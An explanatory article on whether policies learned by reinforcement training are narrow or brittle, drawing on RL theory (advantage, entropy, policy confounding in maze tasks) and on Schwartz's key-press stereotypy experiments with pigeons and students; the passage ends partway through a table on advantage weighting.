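# Are policies learned by reinforcement training brittle and narrow?

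## Reinforcement training and what it means for a policy to be narrow

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. It also has a reputation for producing systems that score very well on their training task but fail after a small change, such as a moved wall. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that do badly on even slightly adjusted versions of their training environments. It adds that much of the field tested systems in the same environments used to train them, which would hide the problem.

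People call policies learned by reinforcement training narrow, brittle, or overfitted. These words cover several different faults, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires a few technical concepts.

### A corridor with a reward at one end

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, illustrates the basic terms. An agent, the system being trained, starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Reaching cell 5 earns a reward of 1, reaching cell 1 earns nothing, and either one ends the attempt. The agent's *state* is the cell it is in, and its *actions* are left and right. A *trajectory* is one whole attempt, such as moving right to cell 4, left to 3, right to 4, then right to 5 for a reward of 1. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it consists of three numbers, the probabilities of stepping right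 from cells 2, 3 and 4. For a game-playing agent or a language model, the policy is a neural network, which can have billions of adjustable parameters. It takes in a screen or a stretch of text and gives a probability for every button or every possible next word fragment.

Suppose training starts from a policy that tosses a fair coin everywhere. From cells 2, 3 and 4 the agent then reaches the reward with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. These averages are the *values* of the cells under that policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average result in the same state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, writes it as

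$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s,a) is the average total reward from taking action a once and following the policy afterwards. Stepping right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, so its advantage is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. Stepping left has an advantage of −0.25.

The training procedure doesn't know these numbers and has to work from samples. After an attempt it goes back over the actions the agent took. Where the attempt turned out better than average from that state onwards, it shifts the parameters so as to make the action more probable, and where it turned out worse, less probable. This is the *policy-gradient* update:

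$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(G - V(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size, G for the reward the agent collected from that point on, and π(a|s) for the probability the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The bracket is a noisy estimate of the advantage from a single attempt.

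Suppose the probability of going right from cell 3 is 1/(1+e^(−θ)), with θ = 0 and a step size of 1. If the agent steps right twice and collects the reward, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the gradient is also 0.5, so θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the agent instead goes left, turns round and still reaches cell 5, the update credits the leftward step from cell 3 as much as the later rightward one, because both came before the reward. A single attempt therefore can't show which steps helped. Training still favours going right on average, because a reward follows three in four rightward steps from cell 3 and only one in four leftward ones.

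All this assumes that the attempts came from the current policy. Methods that require this are called *on-policy*. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), probably the best known of them, collects fresh attempts, learns from them and then discards them. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from attempts by earlier versions of the policy. DQN (deep Q-network), which learns estimates of Q and picks the action with the highest estimate, trains on old experience kept in a replay buffer.

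This difference affects how narrow a policy becomes. As a policy settles, its trajectories become more alike, and an on-policy method trains only on those trajectories. Once the corridor agent steps right 99 times in 100, it hardly ever visits cell 2, so the network can forget what it learned about that cell. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) argue in *Bad Habits* that this makes on-policy methods especially vulnerable. A replay buffer helps only if it is large, because a small one soon discards older experience and holds little except near-copies of what the agent does now.

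### Entropy, and why it falls

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A policy that chooses between two actions with a 50% chance of each has an entropy of 0.693, using natural logarithms. At 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056, and a policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. For language models, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages the entropy at each word fragment over whole responses.

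Entropy tends to fall during training, partly because the policy is learning and partly because of a feedback loop. Rewarded actions become more probable, so the agent tries the alternatives less often, and they have fewer chances to earn reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which is what we would expect from this feedback loop.

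The training loop can come to favour one of two equally good options. Suppose the corridor forks into an upper and a lower passage of equal length, both leading to the reward, and a third opening that is a dead end. The untrained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so either good passage has an advantage of 0.6. In the standard set-up, each action has a preference score, which an exponential formula turns into a probability, and the average update to a score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. That product is 0.18 for the upper passage and 0.06 for the lower. The policy increasingly favours the upper passage because it started out more likely, even though it is no better. Once the policy has stopped choosing the dead end, both advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to restore the lower passage's probability.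 According to OpenAI, several actions can tie for best and an optimal policy may pick among them at random, but there is always an optimal policy that picks the same action every time it is in the same situation.

A policy with low entropy can still be a good one, and the best policy for the plain corridor has an entropy of zero. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a harder case, in which SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that rewards the agent for entropy, failed to learn to fly a simulated four-rotor drone under realistic physics, while PPO learned to fly it well. The paper's explanation is that some critical states leave room for very few actions, and the entropy bonus can draw the agent towards mediocre states where acting at random is safer.

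### Four different failures

**Stereotypy** means repeating one way of succeeding when many would succeed equally well. In *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an agent crossed an open square arena from one corner to the opposite one, and nearly all its trajectories followed the same straight line. This repetition doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as the arena stays open. Likewise, the agent that always takes the upper passage collects full reward on every attempt until somebody blocks that passage.

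Eysenbach (2021), in *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, trained a simulated robot to push an object to a target. Ordinary training produced a policy that always took the shortest path. When the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way, this policy almost always hit it. A policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many paths and often went around the obstacle.

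The agent that kept to the straight line in the arena was trained with SAC, so it had an entropy bonus too. It probably kept to the line despite the bonus because the bonus rewards randomness at each step, which a policy can earn by varying its movements slightly around a single line. Entropy is therefore only a rough guide to stereotypy. Kumar and colleagues got distinct routes by training several policies together, with an extra reward for being easy to tell apart. In simulated walking and running tasks, this set was generally more robust than plain SAC to obstacles, pushes and failed motors.

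**Brittleness** is a large loss of performance after a small change to a task the system had mastered. Eysenbach also reports a task in which a robot inserts a peg into a hole. When the hole was moved by up to 1 cm, policies trained with and without the entropy bonus always succeeded. When it was moved by up to 2 cm, the policy trained with the bonus succeeded 95% of the time, while the standard policy almost never did. Whether a policy counts as brittle therefore depends on the size of the change. Training scores are also a poor guide to brittleness. Kumar and colleagues trained five policies for a simulated runner, and the one that performed best under normal conditions was second worst under a push of medium strength.

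Stereotypy and brittleness can each occur without the other. A policy that steps right in every cell is completely stereotyped, but it still works in a longer corridor. A policy that divides its attempts evenly between two passages is less stereotyped, but it may still fail when the walls change colour if it was using that colour to navigate.

**Poor zero-shot transfer** is failure on a new task with no further training. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) illustrates it with a guessing game. The agent labels an image, and after a wrong answer it receives a penalty and guesses again at the same image. On the training images, the best policy always gives the right label on its first guess. If its first guess on an unseen image is wrong, the same policy repeats that guess forever. Trying other labels would lead it to the right one, but standard training on familiar images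 never requires that. In unseen mazes, such policies run into the same wall repeatedly. This fixed way of acting does no harm in training, but it makes failure on new images and mazes much worse.

The line between narrowness and brittleness is a matter of degree. Kirk and colleagues treat small adjustments and large differences as one broad class of problem. Suau and colleagues single out failures on unfamiliar trajectories *within* the training task, where the agent could have met every situation before. Still, a policy can be narrow without being brittle. A policy trained to navigate a corridor may still work when the corridor is repainted, lengthened or made slippery, yet be useless in a maze.

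**Interference with later learning** shows up only when a network is trained further. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a "loss of plasticity" in networks trained on a sequence of tasks, which can leave a network unable to fit new data, or able to fit them but generalising badly. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), a DQN agent with no earlier training averaged a score of 11.78 at the Atari game Pong. An agent trained first on Space Invaders averaged 5.89, and one trained first on Breakout averaged 12.69, a gain within the reported spread.

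Earlier training can also make learning a new task much faster, depending on which skills were practiced. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) trained a simulated robot to slide an object past an obstacle. When the robot had first practiced reaching and then pushing, it reached about 80% success in roughly half a million steps, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 million from scratch. When it had practiced only reaching, it learned more slowly than from scratch.

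A trained network can also start well on a new task but then learn less well than a fresh one. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested a critic, a network that estimates how good actions are, after training it on 64 robot tasks. On unseen scenes and objects, it began well ahead of a fresh critic, but it lost that lead after one round of further training and then fell behind.

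Separate faults may still share a cause. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) notes a line of research that attributes the general brittleness of these methods to lost plasticity. Its experiments partly support this explanation. Techniques that preserve plasticity made learning more robust to noise on the two harder of three control tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value estimates harmed learning more than plasticity loss did.

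### What a fair test needs

Suppose a policy scores 90 on its training task and 40 on a changed version. The obvious measure is the difference of 50, which Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation gap. We can conclude little from this gap alone, even though it looks bad.

The comparison is missing the score of a random policy on the changed task. If random play earns 38, almost nothing carried over from training, but if it earns 5, quite a lot did. A small gap can also mislead, since a policy that acts at random in both versions will probably have a gap of zero without being general.

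The tester also needs evidence that the changed task is no harder than the original. If a policy trained from the start on the changed version reaches only 45, and random play scores 5, then the transferred policy keeps (40 − 5)/(45 − 5), or 88%, of the possible gain over random play, and most of its apparent collapse came from the task being harder. The peg experiment is convincing on this point because a policy that had practised on the same unmoved hole still succeeded 95% of the time. The experimenters chose the hole positions to make each policy fail, though, so the figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. By contrast, under the largest disturbances that Kumar and colleagues tried, every method failed on most of the tests, and a test that every method fails can't show that one policy is narrower than another.

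Whether the system gets any practice also matters. Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot" only for tests where the system has had no training on, or data from, the test environments. Kumar and colleagues let each of their five policies try the changed task once and kept the best, which is reasonable but makes the test easier than a zero-shot one.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Training a policy on the changed task shows how well the method could have done on it. Testing people who have learned the original task shows whether a learner can adapt to the change without retraining, though people also draw on a lifetime of other knowledge. If the claim is that reinforcement training made a system narrow, as some say of language models, the comparison has to include the same model before that training, because it may already have been just as narrow.

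## Pigeons and students rewarded for key-press sequences

Around 1980 the psychologist Barry Schwartz began a series of experiments on whether a learner that can earn the same reward in many ways keeps using several of them or settles on one. The forked corridor raises the same question.

Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave pigeons two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights, with the top left light on. A peck on one key moved the light down one place, and a peck on the other moved it across. The bird got food when the light reached the bottom right corner, which took four pecks on each key. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. The order of the pecks didn't matter, so the number of winning sequences is the number of ways to place four left pecks among eight:

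$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8!}{4!\,4!} = 70$$

In *Interval And Ratio Reinforcement Of A Complex Sequential Operant In Pigeons*, Schwartz (1982) found that each of the 12 pigeons developed a dominant sequence, which made up more than 80% of all the sequences that bird produced. A bird that used all 70 sequences equally would produce each one about 1.4% of the time. The results were much the same whether food followed every fourth correct sequence or was available only every two minutes.

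The 70 sequences earned the same food, but they probably weren't equally easy. Most birds pecked four times on one key and then four times on the other. A bird can do this by pecking until the light reaches the edge and then changing keys, whereas a sequence that switches back and forth is easier to get wrong. Pecking at random earns food only 70 times in 256, or 27% of the time, so any sequence that a bird can perform reliably is a large improvement. Once a bird has learned one, trying another risks losing food. A small early preference can then grow, much as policy-gradient training favoured the passage that the corridor agent already used more.

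When Schwartz removed the lights after training, the birds' performance fell and only partly recovered with long further practice. That looks like brittleness, although the lights had also been the birds' only way to see their progress, so the new task was harder. When he stopped giving food (extinction), the sequences became much more varied, so the birds could evidently still produce other sequences. *Response Stereotypy Without Automaticity In Pigeons* (Schwartz and Reilly, 1983) found that giving the birds a colour task at the same time disrupted their favourite sequences, which were therefore not wholly automatic. Whether those sequences were habits in the psychologist's sense is a separate question, which depends on what a bird does once it no longer values the food.

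### Students who earned points for sequences that worked

Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, gave the task to 115 undergraduates in seven experiments. They had to press each of two keys four times, in any order, so 70 sequences again succeeded. The students too developed stereotyped sequences, which the task did not require. When only some of the 70 earned reward, they settled on sequences from that smaller set.

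Most of these students later reported that only their own sequence earned points, according to Heltzer and Vyse (1994), in *Intermittent consequences and problem solving*. The mistake is easy to make because a student who repeats a winning sequence 50 times sees 50 wins, whether hers is the only winner or all 70 sequences win. She can find out only by trying a different sequence, and she may miss a point by doing so.

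Schwartz then had students look for the rule behind the rewards. When he told students to do this from the start, their responses did not become stereotyped. But students who had first earned rewards for successful sequences were worse at discovering rules afterwards. In the last of the seven experiments, this earlier training interfered with rule discovery whether or not the rewards were still in force, which counts against the explanation that students were still playing safe for the sake of the reward. They seem to have carried over the approach of repeating what had worked.

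Requiring variety did little to reduce stereotypy. When Schwartz made reward depend on varying the sequence, students developed what he called higher-order stereotypies, fixed patterns that met the requirement with the least possible variation. For instance, if a rule forbids only immediate repeats, a student can satisfy it by alternating between two sequences.

Schwartz came to think that the damage extended beyond key-pressing. *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior* (Schwartz, 1988) describes four experiments in which a history of reward for particular successful patterns hurt performance on substantially different later tasks. Schwartz also notes that the pretraining combined reward with a task that produces a lot of stereotyped behavior, so either could be responsible for the harm.

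### A replication that found no harm

Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, compared three groups of college students. One group had contingent pretraining, in which rewards depended on pressing the keys in a correct sequence. Another had non-contingent pretraining, in which rewards came regardless of the sequence, and the third had no pretraining. All the students then worked on problems in which they had to discover the rule. Each problem required them to press each key four times and to meet further requirements.

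The three groups solved the same number of problems and needed the same number of trials. The two pretrained groups had also become equally stereotyped during pretraining. If rewarding successful sequences makes people repeat themselves, the students whose rewards did not depend on what they pressed should have repeated themselves less. Steele and colleagues suggest that the stereotypy may come simply from repeating the task.

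That explanation isn't certain, because the non-contingent group still received rewards, and a reward that arrives by chance can strengthen whatever the learner happened to be doing. B. F. Skinner proposed this in 1948 to explain why pigeons fed at regular intervals developed odd repetitive movements, though later researchers disputed his interpretation. Separating the effects of practice from those of reward would require a group that practised the task without receiving any rewards.

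Practice also can't explain the other disagreement. Schwartz's pretrained students did worse at finding rules, while those of Steele and colleagues did no worse than students who had never seen the task. In the Steele study, the non-contingent group kept up with the others despite having less opportunity to learn that each key had to be pressed four times. This counts against the possibility that pretraining did harm there too, but that the contingent group's practice with this requirement hid it.

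The difference could depend on how stereotyped the sequences had become. If the harm comes from strong stereotypy, as Schwartz's 1988 chapter allows, pretraining that produced a weaker version might do none. The difference could also be due to chance. Schwartz's experiments averaged about 16 students each (115 in total), and people differ enormously on this task. Heltzer and Vyse gave 24 students a computer version of the grid, with five sessions of 50 trials, and told them to work out how to earn points without worrying about their totals. Some used their favourite sequence in over 80% of trials in three of the sessions, while others kept varying their sequences under the same conditions. With differences that large, a few unusually rigid or variable students can shift the average of a small group.

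Heltzer and Vyse's results also make it harder to treat repetition as a sign of misunderstanding. In one condition, a random half of the correct sequences earned a point. Six of the eight students in it described rules that didn't exist, such as a need to pass through certain squares. The two who avoided this mistake repeated themselves most, which let them see that the same presses sometimes earned a point and sometimes didn't. In another condition, every second correct sequence earned a point. One student there varied at first, but realised that the route made no difference and so used almost nothing but a single sequence from then on.

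### Rewarding variation itself

Pigeons had at first seemed unable to vary their key-press sequences even when they were rewarded for doing so. In Schwartz (1982), *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, a bird got food only if its sequence differed from the one before. No bird produced more than a few different sequences or earned more than half of the possible rewards. Schwartz suggested that a reward gives an animal both information and pleasure, and that the pleasure leads it to repeat what it did even when repeating means getting less food.

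Page and Neuringer (1985) suspected the ban on a fifth peck instead. The ban alone would make a bird that pecks at random lose 73% of its trials. Page and Neuringer dropped it and accepted any eight-peck sequence that differed from the previous one. Their pigeons then earned food on more than 90% of trials.

*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) also describes a loophole in Schwartz's procedure. A failed attempt with five pecks on one key counted as a different sequence, so the bird's favourite sequence would earn food again after any such failure. A bird that alternated between its favourite and a failure would earn food on exactly half of its trials, without ever using a second winning sequence. That rate matches the ceiling Schwartz reported. The procedure kept rewarding repetition, so his birds may not have been acting against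 their own interests by repeating a sequence.

Page and Neuringer then required each sequence to differ from all of the previous 5, then from more, up to the previous 50. The share of different sequences rose until the requirement reached 25 and then dropped slightly. In a control condition, the birds received the same pattern of rewards whether they varied or not, and they were considerably more repetitive. The birds therefore varied because the reward depended on it, not because of how often they were rewarded.

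Page and Neuringer concluded that variability is a property of behaviour that reward can strengthen directly, like the force or speed of a peck. Nergaard and Holth accept that the procedure produces variation but doubt that it does so by strengthening variability directly. Under this procedure, a sequence that has just earned a reward earns nothing for a while. The bird tries it again, gets nothing, and starts to vary, as animals generally do when a reward stops. One of the new sequences then earns a reward, and the cycle begins again. On this view, the variation comes from the repeated extinction of repetition rather than from reward for variety. The control condition doesn't rule this out, because birds there could repeat one sequence without any consistent penalty.

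Some of the evidence does fit Nergaard and Holth's account better. Rewards usually shape behaviour more tightly the closer the behaviour is to the reward, but animals rewarded for varying become *more* repetitive as the reward approaches. Pigeons also vary more when the experimenter forces a pause after every peck. In one experiment that Nergaard and Holth cite, pigeons met the requirement to vary on about 75% of trials with a two-second pause and on fewer than 32% without it. A pause plausibly makes a sequence harder to repeat, which should increase variation if variation comes from repetition breaking down.

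Pigeons, like Schwartz's students, may vary their sequences only as much as they need to. Nergaard and Holth describe birds that had to make each sequence differ from the last one or five. After long training, the birds did this with fixed, efficient patterns. When each sequence had to differ from the last ten, the researchers no longer saw such patterns. Repeating a long enough cycle of sequences would still have met the requirement, but the birds probably couldn't keep track of one.

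People can learn to vary their behavior a great deal. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) asked students to type random sequences of two numbers, and at first every student's sequences differed measurably from chance. After feedback on 5 or 10 statistical measures, their sequences matched a computer's random numbers on those measures. But the feedback came with explanations of the tests, so Nergaard and Holth reasonably question how much of the improvement came from reward rather than instruction.

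Variation doesn't necessarily help people learn something new, though it had seemed to help rats. Neuringer and two colleagues found in 2000 that rats learned a difficult sequence of lever presses only if they also earned food for varying their sequences. In *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*, Doolan and Bizo (2013) tried a close equivalent with 39 students, who had to discover the target sequence 211212 using only the keys 1 and 2. All earned a point whenever they typed the target. One group could earn points no other way. A second group could also earn a point about once a minute for any other sequence, and a third could do so only for a sequence they had rarely used.

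By the end, the students who earned points for rare sequences varied more than those who earned points only for the target, but they typed the target significantly less often. The group that earned points for any other sequence fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. An earlier experiment by Maes and van der Goot (2006) also found that students did best when only the target was rewarded.

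Motivation may explain part of the contrast with rats. Rats that earned food only for the target sequence gave up pressing, so the extra food at least kept the others going, whereas the students kept typing in every group. Doolan and Bizo had also told their students to work out what a correct sequence was. For a student following that instruction, a point for a wrong sequence is a misleading clue, even if it also encourages her to explore. Schwartz distinguishes these two effects as the informative and pleasing sides of reward.

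The case for reward-induced stereotypy is therefore stronger in pigeons than in people. When any of 70 sequences earns a reward and slips are punished, pigeons reliably settle on one sequence, but they vary their sequences again when the reward requires it. Many students also settle on one, though Steele and colleagues' results don't establish whether reward or practice alone is responsible. The more worrying claim is that a history of reward makes people worse at discovering rules. It rests mainly on Schwartz's own experiments, and the one direct comparison by other researchers described here did not support it.

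## A maze agent that stops using the signal it needs

As long as the task stayed the same, Schwartz's pigeons lost no food by repeating one sequence. Suau and colleagues used a small maze to show how such repetition can make a policy brittle. An agent that always takes the same routes can stop using information it would need on any other route.

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only in the starting cell, then walks to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple one. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other. Each step has a reward of −0.1, so the total for an eight-step walk is about 0.2 if it ends at the right goal and about −1.8 if it ends at the wrong one. The agent observes its location at every step, and its network receives the last ten observations together, so on an eight-step walk the signal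 is still in the input when the agent reaches the goals.

Suppose the agent learns to go up at the start when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then follows a separate path to each goal. It no longer needs the signal after the first step, because it is on the upper path only when the signal was green. A policy that always heads for the green goal from there is right every time. This works only because the two paths don't overlap. On some other equally short routes, the agent passes through the same cells whichever signal it saw, so it would still need the signal later.

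For the test, the experimenters put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one and vice versa. After a green signal, the agent now ends up on the lower path, and a policy that relies on location takes it to the purple goal. Such a policy chooses the wrong goal whenever the agent slides, which is worse than chance.

Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in ten separate runs and tested them at intervals on the maze with and without ice. At first the average reward rose in both versions. Later it stayed high without the ice but fell with it, as the agents committed to fixed paths. This decline did not show up in their training scores.

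A further check confirmed that the agents had stopped using the signal. The experimenters swapped green for purple in the network's input, changed nothing else, and measured how much the action probabilities moved. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it changed the probabilities a lot in the top right of the maze, close to the goals. By 100,000 steps, the effect there had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown.

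### How a policy creates a false correlation

Suau and colleagues call the cause *policy confounding*. Their definition starts from a *state representation*, Φ(s), which is the part of the state s that the policy uses. The state here includes everything the agent has observed so far. A representation is *Markov* if, in every state, it is enough to predict the reward and the next representation for each action. In the maze, the signal and the current location together are Markov.

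A representation is *π-Markov* if it is enough for the states that a policy π visits and the actions π takes there. Under the policy with two separate paths, location alone is π-Markov from the second step onwards. A policy that never left the starting cell would need no information.

To tell the two apart, the definition uses the *do-operator*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to separate causes from correlations. The policy π confounds the representation Φ if, for some state and action,

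$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the prediction of the next representation. The left side is the reward when the agent got there by following π. The right side covers every state that shares the same value of Φ, including states that π never reaches, as though an experimenter had placed the agent there by hand. At the green goal the left side is +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable that the full task requires, the resulting representation is confounded in this sense.

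The correlation grows stronger as the trajectories become narrower. Suppose both signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability q. Then a fraction q of its visits to the upper path follow a green signal. At q = 0.5, location and signal are uncorrelated. At q = 0.99, only one visit in a hundred follows a purple signal, and a batch of 32 independent visits has a 72% chance of containing no such case (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). The network then gets hardly any correction for ignoring the signal. Because a neural network shares parameters across states, new experience on the usual path can also change its outputs for other states. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would avoid this.

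Many false cues come from the training data instead. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to answer factual questions by web search and maths questions by running code. The factual questions had a particular formatting cue, and when the experimenters added it to a maths question, the agent searched the web. Someone could have found that correlation by inspecting the questions before training, but the maze's false correlation can't be found this way because location doesn't predict the signal until the agent has a policy that links them.

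### A new route in a familiar place

Suau and colleagues use the term *out-of-trajectory generalisation* for coping with unfamiliar routes through the same environment. Their example is an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and to make copies. One day, when it is sent for coffee, the corridor that is the quickest way to the machine is blocked. The robot takes the longer way through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. During training it had only ever entered that room to make copies, so it had no need to check the order there.

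A wet floor or a request for a glass of water would be a different kind of test, because the robot has never practised with either and its failure might show only a lack of experience. But the robot could always walk through the printer room on the way to the coffee machine.

A blocked corridor and a patch of ice also change the environment, but their purpose is to move the agent onto a route it could have taken during training. In the maze, the agents' performance on the ice first improved and then declined, which supports this reading. Unfamiliarity with the ice alone would not explain the decline.

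Two further environments show that the problem doesn't depend on the maze's layout. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the left end of a corridor and take it to a door at the right end. In the original version, its observations don't show whether it has the key, so it should infer this from its past locations. In training, however, it always has the key when it gets near the door, so its current location alone is enough. The test starts the agent close to the door without the key.

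In Diversion, the agent sees everything it needs at each step. Seven of the eight numbers in its observation give its column, and the last gives its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row number until a diversion sign forces it down. In both environments, PPO agents did well in training and badly in the test, as they had in the maze.

A confounded policy can also come to depend on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. In a fourth example, which Suau and colleagues analyse without training an agent, the agent can see a clock as it walks from a fixed start to a fixed goal. If it always takes the same steps, it can infer its position from the time, and it could choose every action by the clock. A single delay would then make it take every later action in the wrong place.

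### Timers, postures and memorised moves

Researchers had already found agents relying on such cues but had not given the general explanation. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as background objects such as clouds, which move backwards as Sonic advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000.

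When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the gains look real, but they are only about 10%. The timer was therefore harmful but was not the main obstacle to playing new levels. The clouds remained visible and could serve as a similar cue, as the opponent's paddle can for an agent playing Pong.

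In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained simulated robots to walk or run, then had one agent take over from another mid-run. On Humanoid, a two-legged body that is hard to balance, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. For SAC, which has an entropy bonus, the figures were 0.92% and 38.0%. The original agents rarely failed when they continued from the same positions, so the positions were manageable.

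Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture, and couldn't reliably recover from another agent's posture. On Ant, a four-legged body that seldom falls over, SAC and PPO agents failed less than 5% of the time after a takeover. A narrow policy evidently does less damage in tasks where mistakes are less likely to cause failure.

Lan and colleagues also reduced these failures without removing the stereotypy. During training, they restarted SAC agents from promising positions in their own earlier attempts, choosing those where the agent now expected to do worst. With the same amount of training, the failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.77%. These agents still ran in a single posture, but they had learned to get back into it from others. The original agents therefore failed because they had too little practice at recovering,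 not because they ran in only one way.

Suau and colleagues count the posture example as a simple form of policy confounding. That is plausible, because an agent that always holds one posture never has to learn how the right movement depends on posture. But the agent may never have experienced some of the other agents' postures, and that inexperience would explain the failure just as well. The maze is better evidence because it shows the agent losing something it had learned.

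A third case is a program that memorises moves. The Atari games in a standard test platform used to be deterministic, so the same button presses always had the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program called the Brute, which replays the best sequence of actions it has found and occasionally tries a random one. They then added *sticky actions*, which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's average score went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

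This comparison shows that a program can get a high Atari score without being able to respond to the screen. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because Machado and colleagues designed the Brute to exploit determinism and trained DQN afresh with sticky actions. The results show that DQN can learn without determinism, but they don't show how well a DQN agent trained without sticky actions would have handled them.

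A related weakness appears in systems that learn to predict the results of their actions. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, plans ahead with a learned model of rewards and values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's predictions became less accurate the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions that its policy prefers, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

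### Widening the agent's experience

If narrow experience creates the false correlation, broader experience should weaken it. Suau and colleagues first tested this with DQN. With a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, the agent still performed optimally with and without ice long after it had settled on a policy. With a buffer of only 10,000 steps, which soon fills with nearly identical experiences, its performance on the ice declined.

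Random actions helped too. The small-buffer DQN agent coped with the ice when it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random instead of reducing that share to zero. PPO kept its performance when the environment replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. The same approach worked in Diversion but failed in Key2Door. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them can change which policy is best. For example, the shortest route may run along a cliff edge, which is a poor choice for an agent that sometimes moves at random.

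Practice on extra states may help even with situations the agent could never have reached in training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that this practice works like adding varied examples to a data set and can encourage the network to learn features that carry over to new situations. It also warns that the agent may learn from inaccurate targets in the extra states.

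### Giving rare cases more weight

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) proposes the advantage as a remedy for these shortcuts, which the title calls habits. Many policy-gradient methods already use the advantage, which subtracts the value of a state from the reward. They usually do this to make the updates less noisy, but Suau shows that it also gives rare cases more weight.

In this version of Key2Door the corridor has locations 0 to 6, the agent starts at location 2, and it can see whether it has the key. It earns 1 for opening the door with the key and nothing for reaching the door without it, and each step costs 0.01. Suppose the network's value estimate depends only on location. At location 6 this estimate averages over every combination of state and action that occurs there. Let P be the share of one combination, such as having the key and moving right, let Q be its average total reward,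 and let Q̃ be the average for all the other combinations. Then

$$V = PQ + (1-P)\tilde{Q},$$

$$A = Q - V = (1-P)(Q-\tilde{Q}).$$

The advantage is therefore proportional to one minus the combination's probability given the representation. A combination that makes up 95% of the cases gets a factor of 0.05, while one that makes up 5% gets a factor of 0.95. Suau calculated the effect at location 6 for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities:

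| Probability of the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

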